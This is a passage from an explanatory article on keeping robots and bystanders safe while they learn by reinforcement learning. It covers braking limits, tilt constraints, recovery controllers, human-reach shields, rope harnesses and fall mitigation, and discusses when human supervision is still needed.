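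Gentle limits can be dangerous if they also apply to braking. Thumm and Althoff, in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, limit each joint of a simulated arm to a speed v of 2 radians per second, an acceleration a of 2 radians per second squared, and a jerk j, the rate at which acceleration changes, of 15 radians per second cubed. Stopping a joint from full speed then takes

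T = v/a + a/j

or 1.13 seconds, during which the joint turns another 65 degrees. For emergency braking, they raise the limits on acceleration and jerk to 10 and 400, the most the hardware allows. The joint then stops in 0.225 seconds, after 13 degrees.

A fixed box like HIL-SERL's keeps an arm inside its workspace, but no single command determines where a walking robot ends up. Ha and colleagues therefore trained the Minitaur to walk forwards and backwards in the same session, and before each episode the software picked the direction towards the centre of the training area. In simulation, the robot left the area only 5 to 10 per cent as often as one learning a single direction. The method works as long as a half-trained policy moves the robot roughly the right way, but it can fail when the robot gets stuck in a corner.

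Engineers have to choose all these limits before training, for a particular robot and room. A slow, weak arm can still knock over a glass inside its permitted box, and the box does not protect someone who reaches into it.

### A tilt limit inside the learning objective

Software can cap a motor's torque directly, but a robot's tilt results from many earlier actions. Ha and colleagues made the tilt part of what the agent optimises. They allowed the Minitaur's body a pitch p of up to 15 degrees forwards or backwards and a roll r of up to 30 degrees sideways, which gives a safety margin at each step:

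f = min(15° − |p|, 30° − |r|)

If the robot pitches by 20 degrees and rolls by 10, the margin is −5 degrees. The agent has to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the expected margin at zero or above. To achieve this, it learns from the sum

reward + λf

The weight λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. When the margin is negative on average, the software raises λ, which increases the penalty for tilting. When the margin is positive, the software lowers λ, so walking counts for more in training. Unlike a fixed penalty, this one keeps growing until the agent stays within the limit.

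The robot needed no manual resets in two of three training runs on flat ground. In the third, it got stuck in a corner and needed two. Each run took about an hour and a half and produced a forward and a backward gait. The 2018 experiment in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* used the same type of robot and needed hundreds of interventions in a single run. On a soft mattress and on doormats with crevices, Ha and colleagues still needed 20 to 30 manual resets, which they attribute largely to the smaller training area.

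These figures reflect human labour more than safety. The Minitaur could fall without needing a manual reset, because a hand-written program stood it up again. In simulation, the agent fell about 40 times with the tilt constraint and more than 100 times without it. A well-chosen fixed penalty led to even fewer falls, but finding the right one takes many training runs, which may break a real robot.

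Like any penalty, the constraint can't prevent the first fall. It also applies to an average. If the margin is 10 degrees in nine episodes out of ten and the robot pitches by 60 degrees in the tenth, the average margin is still positive, at 4.5 degrees.

Learning methods can also fail to meet their constraints at all. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) gave two constrained methods a limit of 0.05 falls per episode on simulated robots. Both met it on an easy task. On a model of the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, one ended at 0.96 falls per episode, and over all of training it fell about twice as often as PPO, a standard on-policy method with no constraint.

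### A second controller for emergencies

A recovery policy is a separate controller that takes over when the robot is close to danger and steers it back to a safe state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used one to train a real A1. The recovery policy took over if the body tilted by more than about 15 degrees, was lower than 20 or higher than 30 centimetres, or moved sideways or rolled too fast.

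Deciding when to hand control back is harder. An agent that regains control too early may immediately cause another emergency. In simulation, Yang and colleagues used an approximate model of the robot's motion to predict whether the agent would stay out of danger for the next few steps. Predicting 20 steps ahead, about a third of a second, reduced falls in one task from 551 to 204, but the recovery policy was in control almost twice as often. The real robot lacked the computing power for this check, so its recovery policy kept control for one second instead.

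The A1 did not fall during 45 minutes of learning to walk with less energy, or during 29 minutes of learning a catwalk gait with its feet close together. In a third task, after some training in simulation, it learned to balance on two diagonally opposite legs and fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes. The recovery policy controlled about 20 per cent of the steps at the start of the first task and almost none by the end. In the two-leg task, the policy's share fell only from 82.5 to 67.5 per cent, so the agent still controlled only about a third of the steps.

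This is good evidence that a recovery policy can protect a real robot, but the agent had a fairly safe task. It adjusted step timing and foot placement, and a conventional controller calculated the torques. An agent that sets joint angles directly, as the A1's did in *A Walk in the Park*, can do more damage. Even with no falls in 74 minutes, the true rate could be as high as one fall every 25 minutes.

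The method also requires a lot of preparation. Yang and colleagues needed a recovery controller that already worked, and they adjusted the trigger while a random policy controlled the real robot. Their trigger measures only the robot's posture and movement, so an A1 that walks upright towards a staircase or a child won't set it off.

### Learning from two controllers

When a recovery policy intervenes, its actions can end up in the agent's training data. On-policy methods assume that the agent's own policy chose every action. They compare the result of each action with what the agent expected and change the policy's parameters by

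∇log π(a | s) × A

Here A is the advantage, the amount by which the result was better than expected, and ∇log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely.

Suppose a tilting robot can either crouch or take a step. The agent would crouch 10 per cent of the time. Both actions work equally well, and each turns out 1 point better than expected. If a single parameter controls the choice in the usual way, each crouch raises it by 0.9 and each step lowers it by 0.1. The average change then depends on who chose the actions:

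Agent chooses: 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0

Recovery policy always crouches: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

The agent correctly leaves its policy unchanged when it learns from its own data, but it learns to crouch when it uses the recovery policy's data, although there is no evidence that crouching is better than stepping.

The usual correction, importance sampling, weights each action by the agent's probability of choosing it divided by that of the controller that chose it. Many recovery controllers always choose the same action in a given state, so they have no probability density over actions and the weight is undefined.

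Daneshmand and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the recovery policy's actions out of the update. The probability of a whole episode is a product of three factors:

P(episode) = (how the world responds) × (the agent's choices) × (the recovery policy's choices)

Only the agent's choices depend on the parameters being trained, so the other two factors disappear when the gradient of the logarithm is taken. The result is the masked gradient:

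∇J = E[R × Σ ∇log π(a_t | s_t)], summed only over steps where the agent was in control

R is the discounted reward for the entire episode, including rewards received during and after a recovery. If the agent causes an emergency and the recovery policy fails to prevent a fall, the fall still counts against the agent's earlier actions.

The masked gradient is unbiased for the combined performance of the agent and the recovery policy, not for the agent's performance alone, so the agent can learn to depend on being rescued. On the simulated Go1, the recovery policy still controlled about 5 per cent of the steps at the end of training. When the researchers switched it off, the robot fell 0.39 times per episode.

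Masking also means that the agent learns nothing directly from the recovery policy's actions. SafeExplorer therefore adds a term that makes the agent imitate the recovery policy, but only in recoveries that succeeded. On a simulated four-legged robot with an unreliable recovery policy, the complete system reached the target score in all ten training runs. Versions that did not filter out failed recoveries reached it in at most two.

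### Fewer falls, if the recovery controller works

SafeExplorer greatly reduced the number of falls on three simulated robots. However, its recovery policies also had to be trained, and the robots fell during that training. The last column of the table includes those falls and assumes that each recovery policy is used for only one training run.

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including recovery training |
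|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (moves in a flat plane) | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant (four legs) | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Unitree Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The larger reductions apply to a laboratory that already has a recovery controller. Even with one, the Go1 fell 830 times in 16 million steps, a run that would take more than nine days at the A1's rate of 20 commands per second.

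A weak recovery controller can be worse than none. On a simulated two-legged walker, an agent without one fell about 38,000 times. With a controller that could prevent 97 per cent of imminent falls, the agent fell about 9,600 times, but with one that could prevent 72 per cent, it fell about 120,000 times and hardly learned to walk. The weaker controller took over in every emergency, including ones the agent might have survived. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a recovery controller before training by starting it in a few hundred states from which the robot would otherwise fall and counting how many falls it prevents.

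Even a good recovery policy cannot help if nothing activates it. The original trigger for the walker combined height and tilt into a single distance from the normal standing pose, and when the robot sank straight down, this distance never grew large enough to activate the policy. In those experiments, 61 per cent of the falls happened in episodes where the trigger never fired. A person watching would have recognised the collapse immediately, though probably too late to stop it.

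### Halting before a person is within reach

None of these methods protects bystanders directly. A shield blocks any movement that could violate a safety rule, whatever the agent proposes. Thumm and Althoff's rule requires the arm to have stopped completely before a person could touch it.

Their agent chooses new joint targets five times a second, and the shield checks the resulting movement 250 times a second. At each check, the shield plans the next short movement and a way to brake to a halt afterwards. It calculates all the space the arm could sweep through before it stops and all the space the person could reach in that time. If the two don't overlap, the arm makes the planned movement. Otherwise, it brakes along the last path that passed the check. Since the arm starts at rest and moves only when it has a safe way to stop, it always has one.

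The longer the arm takes to stop, the farther a person can reach in that time. Thumm and Althoff assume that a hand moves at 2 metres per second, so it covers 45 centimetres during the 0.225 seconds of hard braking, or 2.3 metres if the arm brakes gently. If a supervisor had to press a button first, the 0.8 seconds of reaction time and signal delay assumed earlier would increase the distance to about 2 metres even with hard braking.

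Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using recorded movements of a real person who walks up to a table and works with a wrench. The arm hit the person in about 20 per cent of episodes without the shield, but the moving arm never hit the person with it. Both agents reached about 65 per cent of their goals. In a second test, the person blocked the shortest path. The agent without the shield kept colliding and never learned to reach the goal, while the shielded agent learned to go around the person.

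The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- No part of the person moves faster than 2 metres per second. ISO uses this figure for positioning safeguards, but someone lunging to catch a falling object can exceed it.
- The system knows where the person's joints are, to within a fixed error. A motion-capture system can provide this, but someone it fails to detect has no protection.
- The arm follows its planned path exactly. Thumm and Althoff point to another method that allows for small deviations.

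Even if all of this holds, a person can walk into the stationary arm, which happened in about 10 per cent of episodes in the first test. That is usually harmless, but not if the arm is holding a knife or a hot pan. The shield also doesn't cover objects that the arm drops or throws. Its guarantee assumes that the arm is safe once it has stopped, so it doesn't apply to a walking robot in mid-stride.

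### Catching the robot or softening its fall

A physical support can catch a robot when its software fails to keep it upright. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) hung a ToddlerBot, a humanoid 56 centimetres tall and weighing 3.4 kilograms, from a robot arm by four elastic ropes. As the humanoid walks on a treadmill, the arm follows its horizontal movements and supports part of its weight. If the humanoid pitches too far or pulls hard on the ropes, the system stops the episode and the arm lifts it back up. The arm thus catches and resets the robot, which a person would otherwise do.

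A policy trained in simulation roughly doubled its walking speed after 20 minutes of training on this real set-up. In a separate task, the humanoid learned from scratch to swing back and forth on the ropes within 15 minutes.

The support has to decrease during training, or the agent comes to depend on it. When the arm stayed high throughout training, the humanoid's reward rose quickly but collapsed once the researchers lowered the arm for a test. When the arm started low, the humanoid fell often and learned slowly. Hu and colleagues therefore lowered the arm by 2 centimetres over 50,000 steps, but engineers have to design a new schedule for each task.

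The arm can carry only 5 kilograms. For full-size humanoids, Hu and colleagues suggest an industrial arm or an overhead crane. Either could catch a 60-kilogram robot, but people would then have to stay away from two powerful machines that move by themselves.

A robot without a harness can at least learn to fall with less damage. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the Unitree G1, a full-size humanoid, to do this. A small neural network uses the robot's tilt, rotation and joint movements to predict whether a fall has become unavoidable. If so, a second policy takes over to limit the damage. Its training penalises contact forces on the head and hands 1,000 times as heavily as those on the shins, and 2,000 times as heavily as those on the torso, so the robot learns to land on its sturdier parts.

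Meng and colleagues trained the system in simulation and also tried it on a real G1. They report that it reduced peak contact forces by 68.3 per cent and peak joint torques by 78.4 per cent, and prevented 99.3 per cent of collisions involving fragile parts. The robot's own sensors can't measure contact forces, so figures like these require a simulator or extra instruments.

The network learned to recognise a fall from the last 100 milliseconds before impact, far less time than a person needs to react. But its examples came from a trained walking policy that researchers had disturbed, for instance by pushing the robot or making its feet slip. An untrained agent moves very differently, and the network might mistake its constant lurching for falls or miss real ones. SafeFall is also designed to protect the robot rather than people nearby. A full-size humanoid weighs 30 to 80 kilograms and could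 still hurt someone underneath it, even if it lands on its torso.

### Does anyone still have to watch?

Some robots arguably don't need constant watching. Automatic protections react within milliseconds and don't depend on a person staying alert. The Minitaur completed two training runs without anyone touching it, and the A1 learned two gaits without falling. Hu and colleagues chose a light humanoid partly so that it could train unattended without damaging itself or its surroundings. AutoSERL was meant to remove the need for human takeovers in manipulation. If the worst likely outcome is a broken leg on a cheap robot, paying someone to watch for hours may cost more than the repair.

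Each protection covers only the dangers its designers thought of. The tilt constraint does not cover stairs, the shield does not cover dropped objects, and the walker's trigger did not activate when the robot sank to the floor. Several protections can also fail together. The tilt constraint, the A1's recovery trigger and SafeFall's predictor all depend on readings of the robot's orientation, so on a robot that used all three, one loose sensor could disable them all. Daneshmand and colleagues write that complete safety also requires hardware safety mechanisms, human supervision, emergency stops and formal validation, and that "SafeExplorer replaces none of them".

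How closely a person must watch a robot depends on what happens when a protection fails. A Minitaur stuck in a corner does no harm, so a person can do other work until the software alerts them. If a robot arm's tracking system loses track of someone, the arm keeps moving and gives no warning. Only a separate safeguard or a person who is already watching can stop it. A supervisor with so little to do may be looking away, as Uber's operator was.

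It is therefore safer to fence in robots that can injure people, as factories do, with a gate that cuts the power when it opens. The supervisor is then needed mainly when someone has to go inside, and automatic resets like those of the ToddlerBot's arm reduce how often that happens.
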